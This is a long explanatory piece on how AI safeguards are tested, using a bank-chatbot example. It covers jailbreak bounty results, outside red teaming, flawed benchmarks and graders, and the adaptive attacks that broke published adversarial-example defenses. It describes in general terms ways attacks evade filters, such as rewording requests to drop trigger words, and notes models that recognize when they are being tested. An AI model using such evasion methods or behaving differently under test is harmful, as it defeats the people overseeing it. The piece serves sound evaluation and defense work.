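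The grader's quick feedback and the unchanged classifiers made the demo easier than a real attack. Anthropic explains that a criminal could judge an answer only by trying to follow its instructions, which is slow and difficult. In normal use, the company could also investigate users who keep setting off the filters and update the classifiers.

Both reasons are fair for chemical weapons, but they are less reassuring for the bank. A thief can see without a grader that the chatbot has produced a balance. An update the next morning would protect other customers, but the thief would still have that balance. The demo was also harder than a real attack in one respect, because participants had only a week.

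On the day the demo opened, the programmer Simon Willison wrote on his weblog that he was disappointed Anthropic had defined success as a single universal jailbreak, because a method that worked on only some of the questions would also have revealed worrying gaps. The demo later gave his point some support. All 339 people whom Anthropic counted as participants passed the first question, though the count probably leaves out anyone who failed it. That question asked about safety precautions for handling a nerve agent rather than how to make one, so the number is less alarming than it sounds. Still, someone who knew only that nobody had cleared all eight questions couldn't have guessed how many people had got something past the filters.

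Anthropic's definition suits some attackers, such as the novice weapon-maker who needs many correct answers. But requiring an answer to every question can make a weak filter look strong. If a method works on each question 80% of the time, independently, its chance of getting through all eight in a single pass is 0.8⁸, or about 17%. This way of counting would be badly wrong for the bank, because a chatbot that revealed seven out of eight balances would pass the test. For the demo, Anthropic also published the number of people who passed each question, which is useful whether an attacker needs one answer or all of them.

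The successor has the same kind of all-or-nothing criterion. Anthropic reports that in more than 1,700 hours of red teaming, no attack obtained answers to all eight questions in detail comparable to an undefended model's. That would be true even if someone had obtained seven full answers and a vague eighth. The testers also spent less than half the time that participants spent on the demo, although a skilled tester may accomplish as much in an hour as a casual visitor does in many. The clearest improvement is in practicality. The new filters refuse 0.05% of production traffic and need about a fortieth of the computing that a simpler version of the new design would, which is little enough to run them in the real product.

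Disagreement over what counts as a jailbreak continues after release. Shortly after Claude Fable 5 became available, a hacker claimed to have jailbroken it. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* reports that Anthropic replied that this was not a real jailbreak. When Anthropic restored the model after a suspension, it published a detailed list of the harms its cybersecurity classifiers are and are not designed to prevent. Outsiders can check future claims against this list.

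### Red teaming by outside experts

Outside experts can examine parts of a safeguard that bounty participants never see, if the developer lets them. OpenAI gave the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) unreleased prototypes of its safeguards, versions of its models with certain guardrails removed, and its internal policy guidance on biological misuse. It also let the institute read the written reasoning of its monitoring models, and switched off some safeguards during the tests so the team could probe parts of the system separately. Specialists in red teaming and biosecurity then searched for universal jailbreaks.

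A tester who can read the monitor's reasoning learns why the system refused and can choose the next attempt accordingly, while an ordinary attacker usually learns only that it refused. If experts with this much help find no successful attack, that is better evidence that the safeguard works than the same result from strangers with less access. If the experts do find one, it is weaker evidence of danger from ordinary attackers, because a criminal without the same access might never find that attack.

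Outside testers often have little time. SecureBio received access to GPT-6.2 Astra on October 26, 2026 and delivered preliminary findings four days later. OpenAI sent updated versions on November 6, SecureBio finished its report on November 13, and the public release followed on November 17. OpenAI advised SecureBio on getting the best performance out of the model, but SecureBio kept control of its methods. In the 18 days between getting access and finishing its report, SecureBio found that the model's own refusals had largely disappeared on one task, but it probably didn't have enough time to rule out an attack that takes months to develop.

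SecureBio also tested a version with no biological safeguards in the model or around it. This version scored 69.8% on evading DNA screening. That score makes the other versions' refusals more meaningful, because refusing would have prevented very little if the unprotected model had been very poor at the task.

Some outside tests measure only what a model can do, though people could easily mistake them for tests of its safeguards. UK AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) measured whether the models could break into a simulated company network, and both did. The institute ran the test with cybersecurity safeguards disabled and warns that the results don't reflect performance with them on. The test therefore shows what the safeguards have to prevent, but not whether they work.

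### Monitoring after release

Once a product is in service, the developer can observe how real users and attackers interact with the complete system. This often reveals that the safeguards wrongly block harmless requests that testers never thought to try. Claude Fable 5 originally switched to a less capable model on too many ordinary biology questions, including questions about symptoms and lab results. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) announced an update that cut these switches by about 85% in the company's testing. That reduction doesn't by itself show whether dangerous requests now get through more often, since a developer could achieve the same reduction by loosening the filter.

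Missed attacks are much harder to count. A request that gets past the filters may also get past the monitor, and a successful attacker has no reason to report the attack. A month without incidents could mean that nobody attacked the system, that the safeguards stopped everyone who tried, or that nobody noticed the attacks that succeeded.

The bank is in a better position than most because its records show whose balance is whose. It can search the chatbot's replies for figures from other customers' accounts. This would catch an exact balance, though probably not a remark that somebody's account is overdrawn. A developer worried about help with weapons has no comparable records to check replies against.

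### What system cards from late 2026 report

The public sees much of this evidence through system cards. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), which covers GPT-6.2 Astra and the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol, reports that jailbreak resistance had regressed and that OpenAI responded by adjusting both models' refusal boundaries for high-risk requests. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, a newsletter commentary on the card, Mowshowitz (2026) praises OpenAI for reporting the regression plainly but considers the problem only partly mitigated.

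Less than eleven weeks earlier, OpenAI had reported that GPT-6 Astra was significantly more robust to jailbreaks than GPT-5.6 Sol. The next model was less robust than Astra before the adjustment, and may still have been after it. If the bank's vendor replaces the language model inside its chatbot, results for the old version are a poor substitute for new tests.

OpenAI also reports that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognizing when it was being tested, known as evaluation awareness, than GPT-6 Astra did. If a model refuses more readily when it suspects a test, tests will overstate how often it refuses in ordinary use. Greater awareness doesn't prove that this happens, but it makes the possibility harder to dismiss. Mowshowitz expects evaluations to become more misleading over time. A separate guardrail model may be less affected by evaluation awareness because it has the narrower job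 of classifying text.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, dated September 1, describes one underlying model with two levels of safeguards. Fable 5.1 is for general use and has additional safeguards that prevent it from performing certain tasks in fields such as biology and cybersecurity. Because both versions share a model, sending them identical requests would give roughly the comparison that the bank could ask its vendor for, with the extra safeguards on and off. Since the safeguards differ, a claim about what "Claude" refuses is incomplete unless it specifies the version.

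### From a tested part to a whole product

System cards cover products that people use, whereas research papers often test only one component, as did the jailbreak studies that Xin and colleagues criticized. Evaluations of commercial models have a similar gap. GovAI, an AI policy research organization, notes in *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse* that today's evaluations largely focus on model-level safeguards and leave out others, such as access controls and monitoring after release. It proposes a preliminary list of questions covering all layers of safeguards and sketches how evaluators could combine the answers into overall "safeguard levels" to judge whether a product is adequately protected against a particular type of attacker.

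The same gap could easily appear in the vendor's reply to the bank. Suppose the vendor reports that its output filter blocks 99% of attacks in a published test. In the bank's product, that filter would work with a different language model, the bank's own system prompt and a tool that looks up accounts. The other layers might stop some attacks that the filter misses, but the lookup tool gives attackers access to real balances, which the published test probably didn't involve. The bank would learn more by having testers attack a copy of the complete chatbot that contains only invented customer accounts, so that leaked balances are easy to recognize and harm nobody.

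## The choice of test prompts and the scoring of answers

Suppose the vendor agrees to such a test and reports that the complete chatbot blocked 495 of 500 attack prompts. This is much better evidence than one refusal, provided the prompts resemble what attackers will send and the answers were scored correctly. Otherwise, the result can mislead the bank just as the single example did, and the bank will probably trust it more because it covers so many prompts.

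### Near-duplicates and trigger words

A vendor can easily write 500 attack prompts by taking one blunt request for a balance and changing the customer's name 499 times. A filter that catches one of these will almost certainly catch the rest, so the vendor has effectively run one test. In the earlier calculation, ten blocked attacks favored the strong safeguard over the weak one by 926 to 1 only because the attacks were drawn independently. If the ten are copies that the filter treats alike, the ratio is 1.98 to 1, the same as for a single attack.

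Public test sets contain a lot of this repetition. *Intent Laundering* (Golchin and Wetter, 2026) used a language model to score the similarity of requests within AdvBench and HarmBench, two widely used lists of harmful requests, on a scale where 1 means identical. More than 45% of AdvBench's 520 requests had a near-copy in the list, with a similarity of at least 0.95. At a looser threshold of 0.85, only about 11% of the requests were unlike all the others, compared with nearly 94% in an equally large sample of school mathematics problems. HarmBench was much less repetitive, with near-copies for 16% of its requests at the looser threshold, against 3.5% of the mathematics problems.

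When Golchin and Wetter kept one request from each group of near-copies, AdvBench shrank from 520 requests to 207. A model that refuses all 520 has therefore passed closer to 200 separate tests. Many studies use only part of the list. Beyer and colleagues found evaluations that used samples of 40, 50 or 100 requests, some of which may be near-copies of one another.

Many requests in these lists also contain trigger words that name the crime outright, which even an unskilled criminal would usually avoid. A model could do well on such a list by reacting to those words without assessing what someone could do with its answer.

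Golchin and Wetter tested ten models on requests reworded to remove the trigger words but keep the harmful purpose. With one attempt per request, the average attack success rate on AdvBench was 3.86% for the original requests and 87.54% for the reworded ones. On HarmBench, the rate rose from 10.55% to 79.10%. On StrongREJECT, which they had not used to develop their method, it rose from 3.54% to 88.06%.

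The trigger words probably don't account for the whole rise. The revised requests differed from the originals in other ways, and one model, GPT-5.1, both wrote them and graded the answers. The tested models, which include Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Sonnet 3.7 and GPT-4o, also have newer successors. Still, the smallest of the three increases is more than 68 percentage points, and grading errors alone would have to be extremely bad to produce that. A low attack success rate on the original lists seems to show mainly that a model recognizes requests written in the style of those lists.

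### Prompts the filter has seen before

A filter may also do well on a public test because its developers trained it on the same prompts, possibly by accident. *Baszta* (2026) describes a guardrail model for Polish whose developers compared its training data with several public Polish test sets. They found 899 of the 900 prompts from one test set, PL-Guard, in the training data. They dropped that test and removed the overlapping prompts from two others. PL-Guard's careful, balanced labels made it a good test but also attractive as training data, and nobody noticed the overlap until the developers went through the data source by source. The bank's vendor may never have checked for such overlap.

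Deleting exact copies helps only partly, because prompts from the same source also share a format, a typical length and a tone. In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026) trained simple classifiers to detect malicious prompts from a language model's internal activity. The 105,000 prompts came from 18 datasets, of which six contained only malicious prompts and five only harmless ones, such as a collection of company emails. A classifier that recognizes the style of those emails can therefore label them correctly without using what they ask for. Another classifier identified the source of a prompt correctly 96.6% of the time.

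Fomin scored the classifiers by AUC, the probability that a classifier rates a random malicious prompt as more suspicious than a random harmless one. When the test prompts came from the same datasets as the training prompts, one classifier reached 0.996. Fomin then kept each dataset out of training in turn and tested on that dataset, and the AUC fell to 0.912. The classifier went from ranking about one pair in 250 wrongly to about one in 11. The loss varied widely, with accuracy falling from 94.5% to 69.1% on one dataset and by only about one point on another. Fomin doesn't attribute the whole loss to recognizable styles, since removing the ones found in the analysis barely changed the results. The test covers only unfamiliar prompts, and attackers who tune their prompts to the filter could reduce its performance further.

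High scores on public tests have also become too common to be of much use to a buyer. *Iris Content Guard* (2026) compares a new guardrail model with its competitors on ten public test sets. Many models had F1 scores above 95% on several of them. F1 combines the share of flagged items that were harmful with the share of harmful items that the model flagged. The developers conclude that these tests can hardly separate strong classifiers anymore.

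*Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (Young, 2025) compared how ten publicly available guardrail models, from companies including Meta, Google and Alibaba, performed on public and new prompts. Of the 1,445 prompts, 1,300 came from public collections, including jailbreaks in circulation since 2022 or 2023, and 145 were written for the study. The best model overall, Alibaba's Qwen3Guard-8B, classified 91.0% of the public prompts correctly but only 33.8% of the new ones. Young reports that all ten models did worse on the new prompts.

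The two groups of prompts are not quite comparable, however, because the public group contained 500 harmless prompts and 800 harmful ones, while all but ten of the new prompts were harmful. A guardrail model that lets nearly everything through is right about nearly all the harmless prompts, so it scores much higher on the public group even if it blocks the same share of attacks in both. The last two columns of the table give the scores on harmful prompts alone, calculated from Young's totals to within a few points.

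| Guardrail model | All public prompts | All new prompts | Harmful public prompts | Harmful new prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-8B | 91.0% | 33.8% | 90–91% | 29–36% |
| WildGuard-7B | 87.1% | 41.5% | 84–85% | 37–45% |
| Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B | 56.2% | 49.7% | 49–51% | 46–53% |
| LlamaGuard-3-8B | 51.1% | 24.8% | 21–22% | 19–27% |

LlamaGuard-3-8B appears to lose 26 points on new prompts, but it was about equally bad at catching old and new attacks. Qwen3Guard and WildGuard, the two best models overall, were much worse at catching new attacks than old ones.

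The cause of the 57-point fall is less clear. Training on the public prompts may explain it, but Young acknowledges that he can't prove this. The new prompts may also have been harder, since they were written for the study in styles that seemed likely to succeed. At least two of the examples in the paper read like questions an honest employee might ask, so a guardrail model was arguably right to allow them. With only 145 new prompts, the scores have a margin of error of about eight points, though that is small compared with the fall.

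A bank that went by the public score would have chosen Qwen3Guard, which came fifth on the new prompts among the nine models for which Young lists both scores. LlamaGuard-3-1B came first on the new prompts, with 51.0% right, but it would have been a poor choice too, because it allowed only 64.1% of the harmless prompts in the study.

### Why the test needs harmless requests

A safeguard that refuses everything gets a perfect score on a list of attacks, and some real products come close to doing that. In Fomin's tests, a prompt injection detector made by Deepset caught 99.8% of malicious prompts but also flagged 82.4% of harmless ones. Suppose the bank's customers send 100,000 messages a month, 100 of which are attacks. At those rates, the detector would block nearly all of the attacks, but also more than 82,000 harmless messages. A detector from ProtectAI flagged only 4.2% of harmless prompts,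 but it missed all of the plainly harmful requests and 92% of the injections hidden in other material.

*Refusing Everything Looks Safe* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) shows that a test can go badly wrong when it leaves out harmless requests. The paper examines attacks that disguise a request by changing how its characters look. Researchers usually test these attacks by sending only disguised harmful requests and reporting how many the model refuses. Zhang and colleagues instead sent four small open-weight models 100 harmful requests and 100 harmless ones on matching topics, both in plain text and in disguise.

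Llama-3.1-8B refused 92% of the harmful requests and 10% of the harmless ones when they were in plain text, and 99% of both when they were disguised. Qwen2.5-7B behaved almost identically on plain text, but it refused 91% of the harmful requests and 30% of the harmless ones when they were disguised. Llama would score slightly higher than Qwen on a test made up only of disguised attacks, although it no longer distinguished harmful requests from harmless ones and Qwen still did so fairly well. Mistral-7B seemed to become safer when the attacks were disguised, because its refusals of harmful requests rose from 38% to 91%, but its refusals of harmless ones also rose, from 1% to 63%.

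The disguised requests came with a standard introduction telling the model that the text was encoded. When Zhang and colleagues put this introduction in front of undisguised text, Llama's refusal rate on harmless requests rose from 10% to 83%. So most of its apparent resistance to the disguise was a reaction to the introduction. The introduction alone made almost no difference on Qwen.

Refusing all disguised text might be a sensible policy, since honest customers rarely write that way. Zhang and colleagues take no position on it, but they object that the usual score can't be used to tell a model with this policy from one that understood the request. They also ran the test with another disguise, under which Llama refused 59% of harmful requests and 41% of harmless ones, so it doesn't completely fail to distinguish them under every disguise. All four models have only 7 or 8 billion parameters,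 and larger ones may do better.

The usual score, which counts only refusals of attacks, can also hide an improvement. Zhang and colleagues followed another model, Tülu 3, through successive stages of training after the initial round. Its refusal rate for disguised attacks fell from 99% to 94%, a change that could be due to chance, while its refusal rate for disguised harmless requests fell from 79% to 48%. A developer who tested only attacks would have missed this improvement and seen, at most, a slight decline.

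The harmless requests have to be hard enough that a bad filter will wrongly block some of them. If the bank tests over-refusal with questions about branch opening hours, even a filter that blocks every mention of a balance will pass. The bank needs harmless requests that resemble attacks, such as customers' questions about their own balance or about an account they share with a spouse. Beyer and colleagues recommend prompts that are likely to mislead a model but are clearly harmless, such as a question about stabbing a balloon. They criticize larger collections that include requests with a possible harmful use, because refusing one of those may not be a mistake.

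### From an answer to a verdict

After sending the prompts, a tester collects the responses, judges each one by a rule that defines a successful attack, and combines the verdicts into a rate. A choice at any of these steps can change that rate.

A model's response depends on details that most reports leave out. Beyer and colleagues ran one attack against Llama-3.1-8B under several reasonable setups, which differed in details such as conversation formatting and numerical precision. The attack succeeded on 71% to 85% of requests, depending on the setup. When they removed the system message, it succeeded on 47%.

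The grading rule must specify whether an attack succeeds when the model does what the attacker asked, or only when the result could cause harm. Responses often meet one of these criteria but not the other. If the bank's chatbot makes up a balance for another customer, it has complied with the request but disclosed nothing. The refusal that mentions an overdrawn account discloses information even though the chatbot hasn't complied. The vendor could reasonably count either case as a success or a failure for the attacker, as long as it tells the bank which.

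Researchers often don't state what they count as harmful. *What Counts as Attack Success?* (Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 76 papers on red teaming language models. Only five developed their own definition of harm, and 23 gave none. Most of the others took a definition from earlier work or left it to whatever grader they used.

Wan and colleagues tested how much the choice of grader matters by giving the same answers to eight automatic graders taken from those papers. The answers came from two open-weight models, Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B, which were attacked with all 520 AdvBench requests. Wan also labeled by hand all 1,040 answers from one of the two attacks they tried. The table compares these labels with those from two of the graders.

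| Grader | Successful attacks on Llama-2 | Successful attacks on Llama-3 |
|---|---|---|
| Wan's own labels | 4.2% | 5.0% |
| HarmBench classifier | 4.4% | 1.9% |
| OpenAI Moderation | 3.5% | 7.7% |

Llama-3 was safer than Llama-2 according to the HarmBench classifier, but less safe according to OpenAI Moderation, a service that flags harmful text. Wan's labels showed hardly any difference between the two models.

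The two graders made different kinds of errors. The HarmBench classifier missed 16 of the 26 Llama-3 answers that Wan had labeled as successes, mostly fake news and fake reviews. OpenAI Moderation scored only the answer, not the request, and flagged 34 Llama-3 answers that Wan had not labeled as successes. Nearly all of those were refusals, many of which mentioned bombs or weapons.

The other six graders scored the two models within one point of each other, so most graders would not have produced a false winner. Only OpenAI Moderation's gap was statistically significant after a correction for multiple comparisons. The human labels also come from one person, and someone else might have labeled some answers differently. But a reader who saw a paper with only one grader's results could not tell whether that grader was one of the two outliers.

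Even with a single grader, the tester may have to choose a cutoff. One of the eight graders rated harm from 1 to 5. When Wan and colleagues counted ratings of 3 and above as successes, the attack success rate was 4.6%. When they counted only ratings of 5, as some earlier papers do, it was 1.3%.

Developers often report that their graders' verdicts agree closely with people's, but a nearly useless grader can also agree closely. Wan labeled only 48 of the 1,040 answers as successes, so a grader that rejected every answer would have agreed with the labels more than 95% of the time. All eight graders gave the same verdict on 928 answers, most of which were easy to grade. They split on the other 112, which included 39 of the 48 successes.

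*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) collected human labels for 6,642 answers that four open-weight models had given under attack, and compared the labels with the verdicts of four automatic graders. In a subset with equal numbers of harmful and harmless answers, the graders were on average only slightly more accurate than a coin flip.

This is less serious than it sounds, because the researchers saved labor by asking people to label only answers that another automatic grader had already marked as harmful. That leaves out the many plain refusals that almost any grader would get right. But that first grader was unreliable. People considered only 1,437 of the answers harmful, about 22% (the paper attaches its percentages to the wrong groups). In one comparison, the attack with the highest success rate dropped to the lowest after the researchers corrected for false successes. That attack makes many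 attempts at each request, which gives the grader many chances to count a failure as a success.

The large automated test of Claude Fable 5 took a vote among three graders. Voting helps when graders make different mistakes, but *A Coin Flip for Safety* found types of request where the graders were nearly unanimous and consistently wrong, so it is safer to have a person check some of the verdicts. Beyer and colleagues suggest checking about 100 examples for each new attack or defense, because either can change the style of a model's answers and confuse a grader that worked well before. When they ran two popular graders on more than five million answers, the resulting success rates differed by up to 25% for particular attacks and up to 24% for particular models.

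A tester can also run the grader on answers to harmless questions, where there is no attack and every reported success must be an error. When Zhang and colleagues did this, their grader reported successful jailbreaks in 61% to 70% of cases. It counted almost any answer that wasn't a refusal as a success, so they dropped attack success rates from their paper and reported refusals instead.

### From verdicts to a rate

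Even when every answer is graded correctly, the rate can differ depending on what the tester counts. Suppose testers try to extract the balances of ten invented customers from each of two chatbots. They make 20 attempts per customer, or 200 per chatbot.

| | Chatbot A | Chatbot B |
|---|---|---|
| Successful attempts for each customer | 9, 2, 1, 1, 1, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 20, 8, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0 |
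| Share of attempts that succeeded | 14 of 200 (7%) | 28 of 200 (14%) |
| Share of customers whose balance leaked at least once | 5 of 10 (50%) | 2 of 10 (20%) |

Per attempt, chatbot B looks twice as bad as chatbot A. Per request, counting each customer's balance as one request, A looks two and a half times as bad as B. The rate per attempt matters more if a thief gets a single try at one customer picked at random, and the rate per request matters more if a fraud ring can keep trying. Both calculations are correct, so chatbot A's vendor could truthfully advertise 7% per attempt, and chatbot B's vendor could advertise 20% per request.

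Grading errors also distort the rate per request more than the rate per attempt, because false successes accumulate over repeated tries. If the grader wrongly passes 1% of failed attempts, A's rate per attempt rises only to about 8%, but its rate per request rises to about 59% on average.

*Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) sets out when it makes sense to compare two attack success rates. It starts from the observation that people use the rate measured on a particular set of prompts to estimate something more general, such as how often attackers with certain goals and resources would succeed. A comparison is sound if it makes sense to compare the two quantities being estimated and each measured rate is a valid estimate of its own quantity.

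They illustrate the first condition with a medical trial. If, say, 65% of patients on a new treatment survive for two years and 40% of patients on the old one survive for three, nobody can conclude that the new treatment is better, however many patients took part. Jailbreak researchers make comparisons like this. One well-known paper reported a success rate of 89% for its new method and 31% for an older one against the same Llama 2 model. The new method was graded on the most promising of 392 answers to each request, while the older method was graded on a single answer.

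Chouldechova and colleagues tested whether repeating a request, without any jailbreak, is enough to get a harmful answer. They sent each of 160 requests 50 times to the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2, at a very high temperature. For 83% of the requests, the grader marked at least one answer as harmful. In an earlier study, the best of 17 jailbreak methods achieved 88% on the same model, also with about 50 attempts. The two studies used different graders, so the figures aren't strictly comparable, but they suggest that a sophisticated method may add little to simple repetition. Chouldechova and colleagues recommend that anyone who scores an attack by the best of many attempts first show that it beats repetition alone.

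A test can fail the second condition because of its prompts. The 160 requests came from that earlier study and were meant to violate the usage policies of AI companies, but some merely asked how a legal adult website works as a business. Chouldechova and colleagues reviewed the ten requests about political activities and found that answering one would clearly violate OpenAI's policy, answering two clearly would not, and the other seven were borderline. When a model properly answers an acceptable request, the test still counts the answer as a successful attack, which inflates the attack success rate.

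The grader can also violate this condition, even if it is equally accurate on both systems. Let *a* be the true success rate, *t* the share of real successes that the grader recognizes, and *f* the share of failures that it wrongly counts as successes. The measured rate will then be, on average,

*ta* + *f*(1 − *a*).

Suppose attacks succeed half the time on each of two chatbots, and the grader is right about 80% of the answers from each. On the first chatbot, it recognizes 76% of successes and counts 16% of failures as successes, so the measured success rate is 46%. On the second, it recognizes 90% of successes but counts 30% of failures as successes, so the measured rate is 60%. The second chatbot looks much less safe, although the only difference is how often the grader makes each kind of mistake.

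These errors matter most for good safeguards. If attacks succeed 1% of the time, a grader that recognizes 90% of successes but counts 5% of failures as successes will report a success rate of almost 6%, and about 85% of the successes it counts will be false. A grader that misses most real successes can instead make a bad safeguard look excellent.

The bank avoids much of this trouble by using invented accounts, but a person will still need to read the replies that don't quote a figure. If the bank is choosing between two vendors, the same testers should send both chatbots the same attacks and harmless requests, with the same number of attempts at each. The bank should also check the scoring of each chatbot's answers separately.

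## Broken defenses in image recognition, 2017 to 2020

Even with perfect scoring, the vendor's 500 prompts would leave out adaptive attacks. Image-classifier researchers ran into this problem years earlier, although their conditions were easier because they could say exactly what counted as a failure. Between 2017 and 2020, researchers re-tested 32 published defenses in three studies and found that the original results held up for only two.

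### Adversarial examples and worst-case accuracy

An image classifier is a program that assigns a label to a picture, such as "truck" or "frog". An adversarial example is a picture that has been changed so slightly that a person would hardly notice, but that makes the classifier assign the wrong label. Researchers often study adversarial examples with CIFAR-10, a collection of 60,000 small color photographs in ten categories. By 2017, the best classifiers labeled about 95% of its test pictures correctly.

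Each photograph has 32 × 32 pixels, and each pixel has three color values between 0 and 255. Under a common threat model, the attacker has full knowledge of the classifier and can change every value by up to 8. Changes that small shouldn't make a truck look like a frog, so if the label changes, the classifier has failed, and nobody has to judge whether an answer was harmful. The bank has no rule this simple, because changing a single word can turn a harmless question into an attack, and an attacker can also reword the whole request.

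Ordinary accuracy is an average over *n* test pictures. Let *f*(*x*) be the classifier's label for picture *x*, let *y* be the correct label, and let **1**[…] equal 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 if it is false. Then

ordinary accuracy = (1/*n*) Σ **1**[*f*(*x*) = *y*].

Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020), in *RobustBench*, define robust accuracy as the share of pictures that the classifier labels correctly under every allowed change. If Δ is the set of allowed changes,

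robust accuracy = (1/*n*) Σ min<sub>δ∈Δ</sub> **1**[*f*(*x* + δ) = *y*].

The minimum means that a picture counts as correct only if the classifier gets it right under every change in Δ. Suppose a classifier labels nine of ten pictures correctly, but for six of those nine, one of the allowed changes would fool it. Its robust accuracy is 30%, even if a million random changes to those six pictures would probably never fool it.

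Testers can't try every allowed change, just as they can't try every possible message to a chatbot, so they search for a harmful one. If an attack fails on 60 of 100 pictures, the robust accuracy is at most 60%, but a better attack might bring it down to zero. (Other methods can prove a lower bound, though Croce and colleagues note that it is often much too low.)

Most attacks search using the gradient, which measures how a tiny change in each color value would affect the classifier's error. The software calculates the gradient, changes the values slightly in the direction that increases the error, and repeats this many times.

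### Ten detectors

By 2017, so many attempts to label adversarial examples correctly had failed that some researchers tried to detect and reject them instead, much as a guardrail model does with prompts. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, Carlini and Wagner (2017) re-tested ten such detectors from seven papers. They considered an attacker who doesn't know the detector exists, one who knows everything about it, and one who knows how it works but can't access the trained detector.

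The original papers reported high detection rates, but several relied on quick, weak attacks. One detector, which read the classifier's internal activity, caught 99% of the pictures altered by these attacks. Carlini and Wagner then used a stronger attack that was still not designed to evade the detector. The best version of the detector they could train caught 81% of the altered pictures and also flagged 28% of ordinary ones. Even against this kind of attack, six of the ten detectors they tested did much worse than their designers believed.

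Even a stronger attack sometimes failed to expose a defense's weakness unless it took the defense into account. A detector for handwritten digits caught 98.5% of the altered pictures when the attack ignored it. When Carlini and Wagner designed the attack to evade the detector as well, it succeeded every time, with changes only about 10% larger.

Another detector relied on a real statistical difference between ordinary and adversarial images of digits. Carlini and Wagner traced this difference to the edges of the images. Edge pixels in the digit dataset, MNIST, are nearly always exactly zero, and the attacks had left faint marks there. Carlini and Wagner found no such difference in CIFAR-10. The detector depended on a quirk of MNIST, as some prompt classifiers depend on the style of their training data, and an attacker could evade the detector by leaving the edge pixels unchanged.

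The most resistant detector ran each picture through the classifier many times while randomly switching off parts of the classifier, then rejected pictures whose labels were unstable. Carlini and Wagner knew exactly how the detector worked, but it still caught 60% of the pictures from their first tailored attack. They found that their search method was poorly suited to this detector, and their redesigned attack succeeded 98% of the time. If they had stopped after the first attempt, they could have reported in good faith that the detector withstood most attacks by an expert with full knowledge of it. The detector did make attacks harder, since the changes to CIFAR-10 pictures had to be about five times larger, but people still couldn't see them.

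Carlini and Wagner had to rebuild seven of the ten defenses because the original code wasn't available, so some of their copies may have been weaker than the originals. This matters most for the tests in which the attacker didn't know about the detector. Weaker copies are a less convincing explanation for the other results, because the attacks that took the detectors into account got past all ten.

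### Obfuscated gradients

*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine defenses from papers accepted at ICLR 2018, a leading machine learning conference. The researchers behind all nine had claimed that their methods withstood an attacker with full knowledge of the defense. By then, strong attacks that take many steps had become standard in testing. But seven of the defenses relied on obfuscated gradients, meaning that their design left the attack without a useful slope to follow. Athalye and colleagues broke six of these completely and one partly.

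A defense can stop an attacker's search for adversarial examples without removing them. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) illustrates this with an imaginary defense that only rounds an unprotected classifier's scores very finely. Suppose the classifier gives a picture of a frog a "frog" score of 0.90. Altering the picture in one particular way lowers the score by 0.05 per unit of change, and the label becomes wrong below 0.55. A change of 8 units, which is within the attacker's limit, lowers the score to 0.50, so an adversarial example exists.

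Now the designer rounds all scores to two decimal places. A tiny change to the input no longer affects the score, so the attack measures a slope of zero and never leaves its starting point. The attack's success rate drops and the classifier seems more robust. But the same change of 8 units still gives a score of 0.50 and the wrong label. An attacker who compared the scores of inputs slightly further apart would see the score fall again.

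The seven real defenses were more elaborate. Some used steps similar to rounding, some added randomness that changed the slope's direction each time, and some put the picture through such a long chain of calculations that the slope shrank to almost nothing or became enormous. The table shows four of them. The pictures and limits differ from row to row, so the accuracy figures can be compared only within a row.

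| Defense | What the original test did | Accuracy under attack, as first reported | Accuracy after the re-test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Converting color values into strings of ones and zeros | Used an attack built specially for such strings | 50% | 0% |
| Randomly resizing and padding the picture | Attacked a small, fixed set of random patterns | 32.8% | 0% |
| "Cleaning" the picture with a second AI model | Dismissed an attack on the whole system as too difficult | 46% | 9% |
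| Randomly switching off parts of the network | Took a single step along the slope | Not comparable | 0% |

These tests had looked reasonable. The paper that proposed the resizing defense dismissed a stronger attack, which would have covered more of the random patterns, as "computationally impossible". Athalye and colleagues carried out such an attack by averaging over random draws.

Sometimes the original results already suggested that a defense was weaker than reported. The paper that introduced the first defense in the table also combined it with training on adversarial examples and reported 80% accuracy against an attacker with full knowledge. But accuracy was only 67% on adversarial pictures made for a different classifier. An attacker with full knowledge could use those pictures too, so the true figure could not be above 67%. In the re-test, it fell to 30%.

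The partly broken defense was for handwritten digits, and the best attack on it succeeded only 45% of the time. Athalye and colleagues could not disprove the original claims for the two defenses that did not rely on obfuscated gradients, both of which trained the classifier on adversarial examples.

### Thirteen defenses with adaptive tests

Researchers took this criticism seriously. Tramèr and colleagues report that the share of defenses tested with adaptive attacks rose from almost none in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. But they got around all thirteen of the recent defenses they chose from leading conferences, twelve for images and one for speech.

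"On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses" (2020) broke thirteen published defenses without new techniques. Many of the teams that developed these defenses had tested them by reusing an adaptive attack that broke an earlier defense, without adjusting it properly to their own. Others had built a complicated attack with several competing goals, which performed worse than a simple attack on the defense's weakest part.

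One team trained several classifiers to differ from one another, hoping that no single change would fool them all. It tested them together against a long list of attacks and reported 48% accuracy when the attacks could change each picture only slightly. But several of the attacks were similar, and they stopped after ten steps. Tramèr and colleagues made each step three times as large, and accuracy fell to 26%. With 250 steps it fell to 10%, and with three attempts per picture to 7%. Adding a very different attack brought it to 5%, and repeating that attack a few times brought it to zero. Running one of the listed attacks properly would have revealed most of the problem, even though the long list made the original test look thorough.

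Another defense combined classifiers using a code that corrects individual errors. Its designers reported nearly 40% accuracy when the attacker could change every color value by half its full range. That is enough to turn every photograph into the same gray rectangle, and with ten equally common categories, a classifier can then be right only 10% of the time. The attack used in the designers' test must therefore have been malfunctioning. Tramèr and colleagues found that part of the calculation was numerically unstable and removed it. With a normal limit on the attacker's changes, accuracy then fell from the reported 57% to under 5%.

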